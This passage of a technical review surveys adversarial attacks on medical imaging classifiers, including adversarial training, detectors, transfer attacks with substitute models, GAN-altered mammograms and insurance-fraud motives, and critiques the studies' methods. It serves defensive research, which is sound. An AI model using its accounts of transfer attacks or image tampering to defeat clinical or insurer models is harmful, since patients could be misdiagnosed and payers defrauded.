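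Konz, Osuala and colleagues (2024), in *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)*, designed this distance to compare two sets of medical images, such as real and computer-generated scans. It uses 464 radiomic features, which are standard measurements of an image's brightness and texture. One example is how often two particular gray levels occur side by side. After putting the features on a common scale, the method treats each set as a bell-shaped cloud of points with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and computes

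d² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

FRD = log d

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance d is the Wasserstein distance of order 2 between the two clouds, so it measures how far the features shift from one set of images to the other. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If an attack shifts a feature's mean by 0.3 and widens its standard deviation from 1 to 1.4, then d² = 0.09 + 0.16 and d = 0.5.

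Mahmoud and colleagues searched for changes that would fool a classifier while keeping the FRD low. They described each change as a mixture of wave patterns, the way JPEG compression describes an image, and searched using particle swarm optimization, which moves many candidate solutions toward the best ones found so far. When the FRD had to stay at or below 0.05, the attacks consistently failed to change the models' outputs much. The researchers conclude that realistic texture fundamentally limits adversarial attacks.

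The result doesn't establish that much, because their search used no gradients. Gradient-free attacks can be weaker than white-box ones, as Square Attack was against the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues. A stronger test would run PGD with a penalty on radiomic distance. The tester would need a smooth approximation for many texture measurements, because they first sort pixels into a limited number of gray levels, and this rounding masks the gradient.

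The strictness of the 0.05 limit also depends on how one computes the distance. Applied to the logarithm of d, the limit allows d to reach 1.05, about twenty times more than if it applied to d itself. Every attack fails if the limit is small enough, so it should be compared with a natural reference, such as the distance between two scans of the same patient taken minutes apart. If attacks still failed at that distance, the case for a real limit would be much stronger.

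Even then, the finding would protect a hospital only if someone checked incoming images for unnatural texture, since an attacker has no other reason to respect the limit. Konz and colleagues report that FRD is sensitive to adversarial attacks, so such a check is plausible.

### Does a successful attack show that the model ignores the disease?

Most of these explanations can be true together. When only a small difference separates sick from healthy, a model has to respond strongly to small differences, which may lead it to use nonrobust features and also give it a sharp loss. An attack can reverse a useful pattern and still leave a texture that no scanner would produce. However, the explanations imply different remedies. If bugs cause most failures from changes of one gray level, smoother training or a different network design might prevent many of them with little loss of accuracy. But a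 more robust model will probably be less accurate on ordinary images if the failures come from useful patterns.

Under any of these explanations, a fooled model may still have been using signs of the disease. In the pneumonia example, the attack reverses the diagnosis by changing the total score from +1.8 to −0.22, even though the white patch still contributes +0.75. This shows only that a fragile pattern can outweigh the patch.

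A model can be fragile even when its images contain no irrelevant features to rely on. Nakkiran trained a network to tell all-white images from all-black ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier can do this with almost perfect accuracy even under attack. But after the network had fitted nearly all of its 10,000 training images, including the mislabeled ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel reversed its answer on almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data produced a robust network.

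A nonrobust feature may still be medically relevant. A faint pattern that predicts pneumonia could be a real change in the tissue that people can't see, or a trace of the scanner used for the sickest patients. The relabeling experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the training and test images come from the same collections and would share both patterns. Saliency maps provide only weak evidence. In an example from Mouton and colleagues, the robust network's map concentrated on the kidney it had to identify, while the ordinary network's map looked like noise. The ordinary network's map shows which pixels it is sensitive to, but not whether it needs them to recognize the kidney.

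Researchers can test the model more directly by changing the disease shown in a scan instead of the noise. They can remove a lesion, or insert one into a healthy scan, and check whether the model's answer changes to match. Testing the model on patients from a hospital with different scanners would show whether the faint patterns it relies on reflect the disease or the equipment.

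## Does adversarial training help in clinical imaging, and what does it cost?

In most studies, adversarial training has made medical classifiers much more robust to small changes. The reported loss of accuracy on unaltered images ranges from zero to about 12 percentage points. Several of these studies tested their models only with the kind of attack they had used in training, so the gains may shrink under stronger attacks.

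### Lung nodules, mammograms and brain scans

Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021), in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, trained three VGG16 networks to tell cancerous lesions from harmless ones. They used 2,600 lung nodules from CT scans, 1,696 lesions from mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions from MRI scans, and kept a third of each set for testing. In adversarial training, each batch was half PGD images and half unaltered ones.

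BIM took ten steps of ε/10 and PGD ten steps of ε/4. Both started from the original image, so PGD here was simply BIM with larger steps. The table gives accuracy at a budget of 0.002, about half a gray level if pixel values run from 0 to 1:

| Images | Clean | FGSM | BIM | PGD | PGD, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 75.4% | 34.6% | 27.7% | 26.9% | 67.7% |
| Mammograms | 76.4% | 30.0% | 28.6% | 27.7% | 63.4% |
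| Brain MRI | 93.6% | 56.4% | 29.0% | 24.3% | 87.2% |

Adversarial training recovered most of the lost accuracy, but it helped less against larger changes to the images. When the changes allowed in training were too large, the networks failed to learn and did badly on both clean and attacked images.

The accuracies measured under attack probably overstate robustness. At a budget of 0.006, PGD left 23.57% accuracy on mammograms and 6.36% on MRI scans. These figures exactly match the networks' error rates on unaltered images, as expected if the attack reversed every answer, including the wrong ones. An attack does this when it pushes the network away from its own prediction instead of away from the correct label. If so, the networks failed on every image they had originally classified correctly, and their true robust accuracy was zero. The accuracies after adversarial training may also include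 some wrong answers that the attack happened to correct.

Joel and colleagues also used the attack for triage. For each test image, they measured the smallest change that altered the network's answer, and they set aside the most sensitive fifth of the images. Accuracy on the rest rose to 81.3% for CT, 80.1% for mammograms and 98.8% for MRI. This implies that the MRI network was wrong on about 27% of the images set aside and 1.2% of the rest. A hospital could send the images set aside to a radiologist. A network also tends to be least confident on images near the boundary between categories, so the method should be compared with referring low-confidence cases, which requires no attack.

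In another early study, by Hirano and colleagues, adversarial training generally did not make classifiers of skin images, retinal scans and chest X-rays more robust. Joel and colleagues, who cite the study, suggest that its results differ from more encouraging ones because of differences in training, such as the use of one-step or multi-step attacks.

### Separate normalization for clean and attacked images

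Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, traced the loss of clean accuracy to batch normalization, a standard component that puts each feature inside a network on a common scale. For a feature with value h, it computes

γ · (h − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the batch, and γ and β are numbers the network learns. An attack shifts the features, so a single mean and standard deviation suit neither group well when a batch mixes clean and attacked images. Suppose a feature averages 1 on clean images and 3 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation 1.41. Before γ and β apply, an average clean image comes out at −0.71 and an average attacked image at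 +0.71. If the network normalizes the groups separately, both come out at 0.

Dual batch normalization does this by keeping one set of these four numbers for clean images and another for attacked ones. The two groups share all other weights. Each training step computes the loss on clean images with the first set and on attacked images with the second, then updates the weights to reduce the sum of the two losses.

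The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on 191,027 chest X-rays, 3,081 slices from knee MRI scans and 6,691 patches from lung CT scans. The attack was PGD, which took ten steps of 0.0025 and changed each pixel by at most 0.005, or about 1.3 gray levels. With ordinary batch normalization, adversarial training significantly lowered clean AUC on the knee and CT images, but the difference was smaller on the larger X-ray set. With dual batch normalization, clean AUC did not differ significantly from that of ordinary training on any of the three datasets.

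The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of equal performance, because the X-ray test set had only 202 images and the researchers required a p-value below 0.001. They could easily have missed a loss of a few points. For pneumonia, which was present in only 2.4% of the X-rays, the adversarially trained networks were less accurate and less stable. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the network with dual normalization came close to the ordinary one but did slightly worse on three findings, including an enlarged heart.

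A hospital doesn't know which images an attacker has altered, so it can't know which set of numbers to use. Han and colleagues compared the layers of their networks and found that, with the clean set, the network processed images much as an ordinary network does. With the other set, it resembled an ordinary adversarially trained network, in which the first 35 layers carried nearly the same information. The network may therefore have its high clean accuracy only with the clean set and its robustness only with the other. To settle this, a tester would have to measure accuracy on both clean and attacked images with the same set, against an attacker who knows which set it is. The study tested only PGD attacks, the same kind used in training.

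### Radiologists' ratings of saliency maps

Adversarial training may also make a network's answers easier to check. Han and colleagues made saliency maps for 100 images of each type. Six radiologists rated how well each map pointed to the disease, from 0 (no relation) to 5 (clear and unambiguous). The average ratings were:

| Training | Chest X-rays | Knee MRI | Lung CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
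| Adversarial, single normalization | 2.20 | 0.74 | 2.32 |
| Adversarial, dual normalization | 2.69 | 2.17 | 2.50 |

Training on images with random noise did not produce the same benefit. In a smaller comparison, one radiologist's ratings averaged 1.14 and 1.35 for maps from noise-trained networks, compared with 2.14 after adversarial training. Even the best maps were far from reliable, since a rating of 2 meant a "doubtful" moderate match and 3 a definite but partial one. Han and colleagues leave open whether such maps help doctors make better diagnoses.

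### Convolutional networks and transformers in pathology

All of these networks were convolutional, meaning that they slide small filters across an image. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and learns how they relate to each other. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs on microscope slides of tumors. One task was to identify three types of kidney cancer, with 897 patients for training and 249 from another hospital for testing. The other was to distinguish two types of stomach cancer, with 191 patients for training and 249 for testing.

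They trained the robust models on PGD images with a budget of 0.0015. AUC under PGD was:

| Task, network and training | Clean | 0.00025 | 0.00075 | 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney, ResNet, ordinary | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Kidney, ResNet, adversarial | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Kidney, transformer, ordinary | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Kidney, transformer, adversarial | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |
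| Stomach, ResNet, ordinary | 0.782 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| Stomach, ResNet, adversarial | 0.754 | 0.731 | 0.679 | 0.595 |
| Stomach, transformer, adversarial | 0.737 | 0.724 | 0.699 | 0.657 |

Without adversarial training, the transformer was far more robust than the ResNet on kidney slides and significantly more robust on stomach slides. Masked gradients probably don't explain this, because Square Attack, which uses no gradients, also succeeded less often against the transformer. At the largest of these budgets, it succeeded on 3.1% of kidney image tiles against the transformer and 24.0% against the ResNet. The transformer's gradients were smaller, so small changes to a pixel affected the loss less.

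Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues conclude that commercial pathology software should use transformers. Their results support this for models without adversarial training. After adversarial training, the ResNet did better than the transformer on kidney slides at every attack budget, and the transformer led only on stomach slides at the two larger budgets. Dual batch normalization did not make the ResNet more robust.

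This study used a wider range of attacks than most. On 450 kidney tiles at a budget of 0.0015, adversarial training cut AutoAttack's success rate from 48.7% to 6.9% for the ResNet and from 13.3% to 3.8% for the transformer. The protection therefore extended beyond PGD, but not to every attack. AdvDrop removes fine detail from an image instead of slightly changing each pixel. At its highest setting, adversarial training raised its success rate from 55.8% to 75.8% against the ResNet and from 45.1% to 64.4% against the transformer. At a budget of 0.1, PGD still succeeded on more than 60% of tiles for both networks.

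The main perturbation budgets are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even a budget of 0.0015 is only 0.4 gray levels, so saving the slide as an 8-bit file would erase the attack. The results show how sensitive the networks are, but a practical attacker would need a larger budget than the one used in training.

### A plastic phantom instead of patients

*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, by Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), reports that adversarial training gave strong protection against attacks with no measurable downside. The program gives a confidence score from 0 to 3 that a CT image contains a faint object, and marks the object's position. Medical physicists could use it to find the lowest radiation dose that still gives a usable image. The 30,000 images show a phantom, a block of acrylic plastic containing cylinders 3 to 7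 mm wide.

The researchers tested the program with FGSM and with Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error, with no preset limit on its size. Before adversarial training, the L2 attack succeeded on 52% of images when it targeted the certainty rating and on 55% when it targeted the position. After training against attacks on the rating, its success rate fell to 7%. For a version also trained against attacks on the position, the rate was 13%, apparently measured on the rating again. Neither version was significantly worse at finding the cylinders. Retraining on attacked images prepared in advance had brought no improvement, which confirms that the attacks have to be generated anew as the network learns.

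The drop to 7% overstates the protection. An attack with no size limit should succeed on nearly every image, but this one failed on almost half before any defense was in place. FGSM, usually a much weaker attack, succeeded on 75%. After training, FGSM still fooled the program on about 60% of images at a budget of 0.1, so adversarial examples existed that the other attack did not find. The other attack may have done poorly because the program gives a single continuous score, which the researchers had to convert into four categories to run the attack. The FGSM results at small budgets are more convincing, with almost no successes up to 0.01.

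The use of a phantom also limits how well the study's results apply to patients. A cylinder in uniform plastic has no surrounding anatomy, so the program may have had few fragile but useful patterns to lose.

### Combining robust training with contrast changes

A network that resists attacks can still fail when a scanner produces higher contrast. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, tried to protect against both with the loss

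CE(f(x + δ), y) + λ · JSD(f(x), f(x′), f(x + δ))

where x′ is a copy of the image with altered contrast. The first term is the cross-entropy on the attacked image. The second, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for the original, altered and attacked images are from their average. An earlier version of the method had used the cross-entropy on the clean image, which gave less protection against attacks.

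They used seven steps of PGD in training and 20 in testing, on three datasets:

- On 6,432 chest X-rays, none of the methods that trained on attacked images lost clean accuracy. Plain adversarial training beat the new method by 3 to 5 points under the strongest attacks but did badly when the contrast changed.
- On 9,173 mammograms, the new method was the most robust up to a budget of 8, again with no loss of clean accuracy.
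- On 3,119 frames from ultrasound videos, both the new method and plain adversarial training lost some clean accuracy. The new method stayed above 70% at the largest budget tested, but plain adversarial training was more robust.

The mammogram result is surprising because the perturbation budget in training was only 0.15. If this is an L2 distance on pixel values from 0 to 1, as seems likely from the numbers, it averages less than a twentieth of a gray level per pixel in a 1,024 by 1,024 image. The ordinary network also kept more than 50% accuracy up to a budget of about 5. The researchers suspect that high-resolution images make attacks harder to compute, which would mean PGD was failing to find adversarial examples. They tested only with PGD and plan to try other attacks.

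### Vision-language models

Adversarial training also appears to work on much larger models. *SafeMed-R1* applies it to Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters that answers questions about images. The dataset had about 89,000 pairs of an image and a multiple-choice question, covering eight kinds of imaging, with a fifth of the pairs kept for testing. One version of the model answers directly, and the other writes out its reasoning first. A second training stage used reinforcement learning to improve this reasoning, which a separate model scored. Both stages included PGD attacks, with five steps of 0.002 and a budget of 0.01.

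| Version | Clean, ordinary | Clean, adversarial | PGD, ordinary | PGD, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 95.4% | 92.8% | 26.1% | 82.3% |
| Written reasoning | 94.3% | 91.5% | 25.1% | 84.5% |

The average loss was nearly 3 points, but results varied widely between types of image. The direct version lost 4.8 points on optical coherence tomography, a type of retinal scan, but gained 1.6 on photographs of the retina. Training took 192 hours per imaging type on 16 high-end processors, compared with 144 hours without attacks.

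The tests used only one attack, PGD on the images, and it seems to have been weak. A strong white-box attack should push accuracy close to zero, but the ordinary models still scored near 25%, about what guessing would give on questions with four options. The original Qwen model, which had no medical training, kept 59.5% accuracy under PGD. A stronger attack might therefore lower the 84.5% considerably.

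### Detecting attacked images instead

A hospital could also leave its classifier unchanged and try to filter out attacked images. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, compared five detectors on the three types of cancer image used in the 2021 study. They trained the detectors on BIM images and tested them on FGSM, BIM and PGD images. At a budget of 0.004, a ResNet detector correctly distinguished PGD images from unaltered ones for 100% of CT images, 100% of mammograms and 90.0% of MRI scans. A random forest was correct for only 67.1% of mammograms.

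Detection worked less well for smaller changes. The researchers consider this less worrying because smaller changes do less harm, but in their earlier study, attacks with a budget of 0.002 already did nearly all the damage on CT scans and mammograms. None of the attacks was designed to fool the detector and the classifier at the same time.

They also compared detection with adversarial training on test sets that were half clean images and half BIM images, at a budget of 0.004:

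| Images | No defense | Detector | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 50.6% | 75.6% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Mammograms | 50.2% | 76.4% | 66.6% | 70.4% |
| Brain MRI | 50.0% | 74.1% | 87.9% | 80.0% |

The scoring favors detection because it leaves out any attacked image that the detector catches, whereas an adversarially trained network without a detector has to diagnose every image. With a perfect detector, the network would therefore score its full clean accuracy without diagnosing a single attacked image. On MRI scans, the detector rejected so many clean images that adding it to the adversarially trained network made the result worse.

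The table also indirectly shows how adversarial training affected accuracy on clean images. The detector made no mistakes on the mammograms, so 76.4% is the ordinary network's clean accuracy and 70.4% must be the adversarially trained network's, which is 6 points lower. The detector was almost perfect on CT scans, and by the same reasoning the trained network was about 2 points more accurate there than the ordinary one.

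### Why the cost differs between studies

The table compares the effect of adversarial training on clean performance with the attacks each study used for testing:

| Study | Change in clean performance | Test attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Joel and colleagues (2023) | About +2 points on CT, −6 on mammograms | BIM |
| Han and colleagues | No significant change with dual normalization | PGD only |
| Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues | −0.6 to −3.1 points of AUC | Six, including AutoAttack |
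| Balli and colleagues | No significant change | FGSM, Carlini–Wagner |
| Martínez-Martínez and colleagues | Loss on ultrasound only | PGD only |
| *SafeMed-R1* | −2.7 to −2.8 points | PGD only |
| Mouton and colleagues | −2 to −12 points on most datasets | AutoAttack |

The perturbation budget probably explains part of the pattern. Mouton and colleagues trained their networks to withstand changes of four gray levels and found the largest losses, while the pathology networks were trained at less than half a gray level. With a larger budget, a network loses more of the fragile features that help it classify clean images. The loss also depends on the data. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) cites a proof that accuracy and robustness must conflict under certain data distributions, so they may not conflict in every task.

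Adversarial training also seems to reduce performance more on harder tasks. At the same budget, the pathology ResNet lost 0.6 points of AUC on kidney slides, where it was nearly perfect, and 2.8 on stomach slides. But the stomach task also had far fewer training patients, and Han and colleagues found larger losses on their smaller datasets, so a shortage of data could explain the difference instead.

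Developers can limit the loss of clean accuracy by including more clean images in training. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), a larger share of clean images raised a small network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.1% to 92.8%. Robustness at 8/255 rose slightly for that network but fell from 48.3% to 46.6% for a larger one.

Weak attacks can make adversarial training appear to provide robustness without reducing clean accuracy. If the attack used in training finds few harmful changes, the network learns almost as it would without them and keeps its clean accuracy. The same attack then fails in testing, so the network also looks robust. A report of robustness with no loss of clean accuracy is therefore most convincing when a different, stronger attack confirms it. The kidney results come closest, with a loss of 0.6 points for the ResNet and a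 test with AutoAttack, though only for very small perturbations.

### What a small loss means in screening

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 patients, 60 of whom have cancer, with a model that detects 90% of cancers, or 54. If adversarial training lowers the model's sensitivity (the share of cancers it detects) by 5 points, it detects 51. Three more patients go undiagnosed, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.03 points. A 5-point fall in specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) would send 497 more healthy people for further tests.

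Small studies can't rule out losses of this size. With 60 cancers in the test set, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 860 cancers.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered scans and helps only when someone attacks a scan. Suppose it adds 5 missed cancers per 100 unaltered cancer scans, but the trained model detects 70% of cancers on attacked scans, where the ordinary model detects none. Training then reduces the total number of missed cancers only if attackers alter more than one in 15 cancer scans.

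## Could such an attack happen in a hospital, and what do regulators ask?

An attack on a clinical image classifier is feasible, but there appear to be no recorded cases outside research. An attacker would need a reason to change the result, a way to alter the image before the model reads it, a good enough copy of the model, and a workflow in which nobody notices the wrong answer. Insiders, such as a clinic that submits its own images to an insurer, could meet these conditions most easily. Regulators in the United States and Europe expect manufacturers to consider such threats, but they don't set a minimum accuracy under attack.

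### Who would gain from a wrong answer

US insurers pay for care according to billing codes, and some providers submit codes for more expensive services than they performed. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, call medical fraud a $250 billion industry and argue that the same financial incentives could lead to attacks on AI.

In one scenario from *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2018), an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if a classifier labels the photograph as melanoma. Dishonest clinics might first send photographs of other patients' moles. If the insurer then checks that each picture shows the right patient, they could alter the real photograph invisibly instead. In another scenario, a drug company adds adversarial noise to patients' post-treatment scans so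 that an algorithm measures an improvement. To show how much money is at stake, the paper cites an estimate that the median cancer drug earned as much as $1.67 billion within four years of approval.

Some motives are less clearly corrupt. A doctor might word a record so that an insurer's model approves a painkiller for a patient who badly needs it. A dermatologist can choose the camera angle, and some angles may produce the answer they want.

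These scenarios require a model's output to decide a payment or an approval, and that use of models was still mostly a prediction when Finlayson and colleagues wrote. They acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care, and the later medical studies discussed below don't describe one either. An invisible change could escape notice, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no attack has happened.

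### Reaching the image

Skeptics argue that scanners and image archives are closed systems, so an outsider would have to break into a hospital's network and alter the right image before the model processed it.

Hospital networks are not always closed to outsiders. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries, where anyone could view them without hacking tools. This is a serious privacy failure, but it doesn't show that an attacker could replace images in a hospital's records. Bortsova and colleagues also note that DICOM, the standard format and protocol for medical images, was developed before cybersecurity was a concern.

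Hospitals have already been hit by a different kind of attack, ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the hospital's AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cites the WannaCry ransomware, which affected hospital systems and devices around the world, and a 2020 attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients.

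An insider can alter an image without breaking into a system. The clinic in the melanoma example takes the photograph, stores it and sends it to the insurer, so it controls the file from the start and the insurer's network security can't prevent tampering. Bortsova and colleagues advise developers to ask whether a system's users have a motive to manipulate its output and whether they could change its input without detection. If both answers are yes, Bortsova and colleagues recommend defenses.

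A second objection is that anyone who can edit a scan has simpler options, such as swapping in another patient's image. Finlayson and colleagues gave a partial answer in their 2018 paper. Retinal photographs, X-rays and skin images can be almost as distinctive as fingerprints, so software could compare each new image with the patient's earlier ones and with all previous submissions. Such checks would catch swapped images but not a small adversarial change, which leaves the identifying features in place. Where nobody runs these checks, swapping is still easier, so a fraudster would have little reason to use an adversarial attack.

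Finlayson and colleagues suggest a defense that doesn't depend on the classifier. The camera or scanner would compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file, at the moment of capture and store it securely. If the file that reaches the model has a different hash, the file has changed, even if only by one gray level. This wouldn't catch a photograph taken at a carefully chosen angle. Routine resizing or compression would also change the hash, so the hospital would have to compare hashes before those steps.

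They don't go as far as asking regulators to block vulnerable models. They argue that full robustness is still a long way off, that a ban could deprive patients of useful tools, and that rules written too early might address the wrong threats.

### When the weights are secret

In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the model's weights and would normally use a transfer attack, which is computed on a substitute model. How well a transfer attack works depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target. White-box tests, in which classifiers fail almost completely, therefore don't directly show what this attacker could do. Dong and colleagues consider black-box attacks the more significant threat in practice.

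Bortsova and colleagues measured this on three tasks: finding diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, labeling 14 findings in chest X-rays, and detecting breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes in microscope images. They used two network designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. Some networks started from weights already trained on ImageNet photographs (pretraining), and others started from random weights. The attacks were FGSM and 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.6 gray levels. The table gives the target's AUC, averaged over both attacks and both designs, when the substitute had trained on the same images as the target:

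| Target and substitute | Retina | Chest X-rays | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained target, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Both pretrained, same design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pretrained, different designs | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Random-start target, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both random-start, same design | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Both random-start, different designs | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

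On retinal images, shared pretraining made a transfer attack about as damaging as a white-box one. When the attacker used a substitute model that had a different design and was trained from random initial weights, the pretrained target kept an AUC of 0.86. Shared pretraining also helped the attacker on chest X-rays, but on lymph node images it made attacks transfer less well. Pretraining hadn't improved accuracy on unaltered lymph node images. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that networks that gain more from pretraining also keep more of the features they learned from it, which makes them more similar to one another.

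The damage depended on where the pixel changes were placed. Shuffling the same changes into random positions lowered AUC by at most 0.01 at this budget.

Keeping the training data secret also helped the defender. When the target and substitute had the same design and both started from random weights, the attack reduced the target's AUC on retinal images to 0.44 if the substitute had trained on the target's own images, to 0.56 if it had trained on an equal number of other images from the same collection, and to 0.75 if it had trained on half as many of those other images. On lymph node images, training the substitute on different images raised the target's AUC under attack from 0.41 to 0.67.

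Keeping the training data private didn't protect a pretrained model, however. A retinal network trained on about 3,900 images saw its score fall from 0.88 to 0.13 under an attack built using a pretrained substitute of the same design, although the two shared no medical training images.

A skilled attacker could probably do more damage than these figures show. On retinal images at this budget, FGSM transferred better than PGD, which fits the earlier finding that plain iterative attacks overfit to one network. An attack that used momentum, or a substitute built from several networks, would probably have transferred better than either. But the researchers could already see faint changes in the X-rays at this budget, and a smaller budget of 0.01 did less damage on all three tasks.

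Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers of clinical products keep details of the design and training data private and rely less on standard networks, pretraining and public data. Following this advice can make a model much less accurate. Without pretraining, the retinal network's clean AUC was 0.86 instead of 0.94, and with the small training set it was 0.61 instead of 0.88. That 27-point loss is far larger than any reported in the medical studies of adversarial training. Bortsova and colleagues accept that such losses matter and recommend these measures only alongside explicit defenses and where performance doesn't suffer much. They also want the methods and data used to evaluate a product to stay public. Keeping the design secret conflicts with Kerckhoffs' principle, and it gives no protection once a former employee or a published paper reveals the details.

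### Two transfer studies from 2026

Deem, Goodman and colleagues found a similar effect of network design in a study of brain MRI scans, *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack* (February 2026). They trained seven networks to distinguish three types of tumor, using a public set of 4,023 images. BrainNet is a modified ResNet. The Dilation networks are versions of it whose filters skip pixels to cover a wider area, and the BrainNeXt networks split each block into many parallel paths.

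FGSM attacks computed on BrainNeXt with a budget of 0.03, or about 8 gray levels, lowered BrainNet's accuracy by only 2–7% and a Dilation network's by 6–11%. Attacks transferred much better between BrainNet and Dilation, which are closely related. On images shrunk from 512 to 160 pixels across, an attack computed on BrainNet lowered the Dilation network's accuracy by about 32%, as much as some attacks computed on networks from its own family. Networks trained on shrunk images without random flips and rotations were the most vulnerable, even when their accuracy on unattacked images was high.

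BrainNeXt was the most resistant, but FGSM is a weak test of resistance. Even with full access to the weights, FGSM lowered the largest BrainNeXt network's accuracy by only about 22% on full-size images. All the networks were also trained on the same dataset, so an attacker without that data might have less success.

In the second study, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (April 2026), Curl, Ampomah and colleagues ran seven attacks on four medical datasets with budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. They also measured how much each attack changed the images, using the L2 norm and two standard measures of image quality. Across 3,500 combinations of settings, an attack's success had almost no correlation with the size or visibility of its changes. For transformers, the correlation with the L2 norm was 0.01. Curl and colleagues conclude that success rate alone is an inadequate measure of risk.

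It is good practice to report how visible a change is alongside its success rate, since people could notice a visible change and detect the fraud. But the experiment doesn't show that success is unrelated to the size of the change in working medical models. The seven networks had ImageNet weights and no further training on medical images, and "success" meant the share of altered images that a network got wrong. A network guessing at random among five, seven or nine categories would be wrong 80–89% of the time without any attack, which is close to the 81% success rate of six of the seven attacks in transfer tests. If the networks were mostly wrong from the start, larger changes could hardly raise the rate.

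In the study's most alarming result, more than 91% of attacks transferred between any two transformers, but for the same reason this may have little bearing on diagnostic products. Curl and colleagues tested transfer among convolutional networks and among transformers, but not between the two kinds.

### Openly released medical models

If a hospital uses a model with published weights and doesn't change it, attackers have white-box access to the model the hospital uses. If a company trains such a model further on private data, its final weights stay secret, but an attacker can still develop an attack starting from the public weights.

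The retinal results suggest how much shared pretraining could matter, although Bortsova and colleagues tested ImageNet pretraining, not modern medical models. The risk is probably greatest when a developer freezes an open model's image network and trains only a small final layer, as Fime and colleagues did with CLIP. The attacker then knows nearly every weight and can look for image changes that disrupt the frozen network. A single attack can also affect a whole group of related systems, as when one pattern fooled seven tissue-image models.

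Open weights also let independent researchers run white-box tests, which a hospital can't do on a product whose weights the manufacturer keeps secret.

### Would a doctor notice?

The third objection is that a clinician also reads the scan. PGD leaves visible signs of disease untouched, so a radiologist should reach the usual diagnosis and notice that the model's is different. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) make this point in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* and say that experts may find such attacks easy to catch.

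They therefore studied a different kind of manipulation that changes what the radiologist sees. They used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which an image generator trains against a second network that tells real images from generated ones. "Adversarial" here refers to training one network against another, not to attacking a classifier, and GANs are a separate method from PGD. One generator added signs of cancer to healthy mammograms, and another removed them from mammograms of patients with cancer.

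The diagnostic model had correctly classified 363 of the original test images. It gave the opposite answer on the altered versions of 251 of them (69.1%), including 42 of the 44 from which cancer was removed and 209 of the 319 to which it was added. These rates aren't comparable with those for PGD, because a model that answers "negative" after a generator has erased the visible tumor has arguably read the altered image correctly.

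Five breast radiologists then judged whether each image in several sets, half of them altered, was real. They identified between 29% and 71% of the altered images. Training on pairs of real and altered images didn't reliably help, and two of the five became worse at recognizing real mammograms. The radiologists weren't making diagnoses, and they had no earlier scans or clinical notes, which might expose a fake in practice. But they knew that some images might be fake, which a radiologist in a clinic would have no reason to suspect.

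Human review protects against PGD only if someone reads the image independently and acts when their reading differs from the model's. Some systems have no such step. The FDA authorized the first autonomous diagnostic AI in 2018, and an insurer that automates its claims would not pay a radiologist to check each one. Borderline cases are also vulnerable, because a wrong answer from the model won't look suspicious when experts disagree, for example about whether a mole is cancerous.

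### What US regulators ask

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, issued on February 3, 2026, covers any device that contains software, including those with no network connection. It recommends that manufacturers model the threats to a device, assess the risks, build in security controls, test them and document the results in their application to sell the device. The controls include authentication, cryptography and checks on the integrity of code and data, which would make it harder to alter an image on its way to the model.

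The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may use other methods that satisfy the law. But section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets requirements for makers of "cyber devices", broadly devices with software that can connect to the internet. They must have plans for handling vulnerabilities, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and list the device's software components.

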